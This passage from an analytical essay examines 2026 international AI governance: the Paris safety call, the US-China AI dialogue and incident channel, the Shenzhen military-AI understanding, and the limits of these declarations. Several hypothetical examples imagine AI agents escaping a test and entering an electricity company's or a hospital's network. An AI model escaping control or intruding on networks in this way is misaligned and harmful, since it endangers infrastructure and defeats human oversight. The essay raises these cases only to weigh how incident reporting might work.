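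The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This is an unusual admission from governments that want AI sovereignty, including France. Only weeks earlier, Macron had called for AI infrastructure independent of both leading powers.

The signatories committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It covers loss of control and misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They agreed to publish their test results in a standard format, except for sensitive ones, and to build a public collection of testing methods. A regulator could then compare two models without repeating every test.

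They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, with independent evaluators checking compliance. This wording protects sovereignty well because each state keeps control of its own rules, but what it requires of Anthropic or OpenAI is less clear. If the competent authority for a model trained in California is American, and the US government sets no standard for loss of control, the companies may have promised very little about that risk.

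The declaration credits several earlier efforts, including a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. It mentions no resolution, so the Council, which can bind every UN member, probably did not adopt one.

### The American and Chinese versions of the September deal

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 and agreed to a new round at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, their teams discussed AI during trade consultations, Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

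During the visit, Xi told Trump that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete (Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026)). Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh of the eight items on China's list.

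*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the agreement, which are nearly identical apart from the names. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but China's list does not use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

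The names are harmless while both governments mean AI in general. If the talks turned to limits, the names could cause a misunderstanding, because an American official who offered to restrict "super intelligence" might mean almost any software, while a Chinese official might take that to mean a machine nobody could stop.

More importantly, neither text defines an incident. Stan reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which would leave each government to decide which incidents qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

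In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union made a more specific agreement. They would warn each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and of unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems, and they would give advance notice of certain missile tests. AI incidents are harder to list. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and spent a night inside an American electricity company's network without damaging anything, Beijing might reasonably regard the incident as a minor embarrassment, and Washington might just as reasonably regard it as an attack.

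### Has the dialogue met?

Both texts promised another exchange in or by November. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

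It is unclear whether the officials then met. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. Neither China's account of the Shenzhen meeting two days later nor a report of what Bessent said on his return mentions the dialogue. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised. If so, they may not yet have done the technical work that Bessent described, because that work needs engineers more than leaders.

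### The Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the day the new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. It adds that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but that he did not define the term. He may have been using it loosely to mean AI in general.

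China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, which he had also said in September. It does not mention guardrails or quote any joint commitment on AI. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

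Bessent made a more definite claim in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". These rules differ, because a drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first but perhaps not the second.

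Being involved is also a low standard, since an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in ten minutes is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work, and that the Chinese account leaves it out.

Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, reached a narrower but firmer agreement with Xi in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was no easier to verify, since nobody can inspect a nuclear chain of command, but both governments included it in their written accounts, so each could point to the other's record of the promise.

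### What the signatories avoided

Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission all want more AI sovereignty, and all signed the Call, as did the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. They evidently consider common standards and shared incident reports compatible with their independence. They may even find them helpful, because a small country that receives other countries' test results depends less on what its AI supplier tells it.

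But the signatories avoided the commitments that would limit their sovereignty most. The Call contains no ceiling on compute, no right for foreign inspectors to enter a data centre and no duty to stop a training run. India and South Korea, which have large national programmes, were not among its first signatories.

The signatories also give up little by asking for strict testing of frontier models, since other countries' companies make nearly all of them. Kenya and Latvia would bear some of the risk from an American or Chinese superintelligence, so they have every right to ask. But their support for testing American models is weaker evidence that they would accept a cap that also applied to any cluster of their own.

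Governments have accepted binding rules on AI in some cases. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These rules cover frontier models sold in all 27 member states, including France, but do not forbid anyone from building more capable ones.

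The Council of Europe, a larger organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The United States signed it under Biden. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not cover national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. Those are the areas where a government would be most likely to build a superintelligence in secret.

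### Why Washington accepts talks with China

Trump and Kratsios reject global governance but have agreed to a dialogue with the one country that might overtake the United States. These positions are compatible because the dialogue has no secretariat, no votes and no power to decide anything. The United States gives up none of its Westphalian sovereignty by attending, and it can end the dialogue at any time. By contrast, even a UN body without powers can publish a report that the United States dislikes.

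Talks with China also bring practical benefits that a large forum could not. China's AI industry is the only one close enough to America's for its accidents and intentions to worry American generals. According to Chow, former American officials think safety talks give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn something too, and the talks give it the status of an equal.

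The third reason is that the United States wants to keep its lead in AI. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Unlike a hotline, a cap on training might be incompatible with staying ahead. Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

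Other countries get much less from this arrangement. If American or Chinese AI agents broke into a hospital network in Nairobi, neither government would be obliged under the channel to tell Kenya. The two governments could also come to treat AI safety as a bargaining chip, and a trade dispute could then delay a warning about an escaped model. They discuss AI safety alongside tariffs and coal, and at their next summit, due in Miami in mid-December, they also have to settle the future of a trade truce.

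### First steps or a substitute for action?

Optimists can point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. They reached their first limits on missiles only eight months after their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees similar value in the September deal, because he thinks working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability between China and the United States more durable. The two countries' armed forces also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

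US-China hotlines have a less encouraging record. The two countries' defence ministries have had one since 2008, but when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Soviet agreements also came about partly because both governments already wanted limits on some weapons and could count missiles by satellite, whereas the Trump administration does not want limits on AI.

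Sceptics can also argue that declarations relieve the pressure for anything stronger. A leader who signs one looks responsible without giving anything up, and voters may assume that someone is now dealing with the problem. The record of the summits fits this view, because the text that the United States and China both endorsed at Delhi was weaker than the one they had endorsed at Bletchley two years earlier. The 1992 climate convention was also meant as a first step, and the world's emissions were still rising three decades later.

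Talks could only have replaced binding action if binding action had been possible. It was not possible in Washington, since Trump would hardly have signed a treaty even without the dialogue. The dialogue therefore seems worth having, even if it is a very small step. The two governments could show that it is more than a gesture by defining what counts as an incident, testing the channel with an exercise and putting the military understanding in writing. None of this would require inspectors or take away either side's freedom to build AI.

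The sceptics have a better case against the countries that signed the Call. Those countries asked for mandatory testing, which they could require themselves. Canada needs no one's permission to ban companies from selling untested frontier models to Canadians. Kenya could do the same, though a developer might stop selling there. If all 20 countries acted together with the rest of the European Union, most developers would find it hard to ignore them. A sales ban would not stop a company from building a superintelligence for its own use, but it would give independent evaluators some of the access that the signatories asked for in September.
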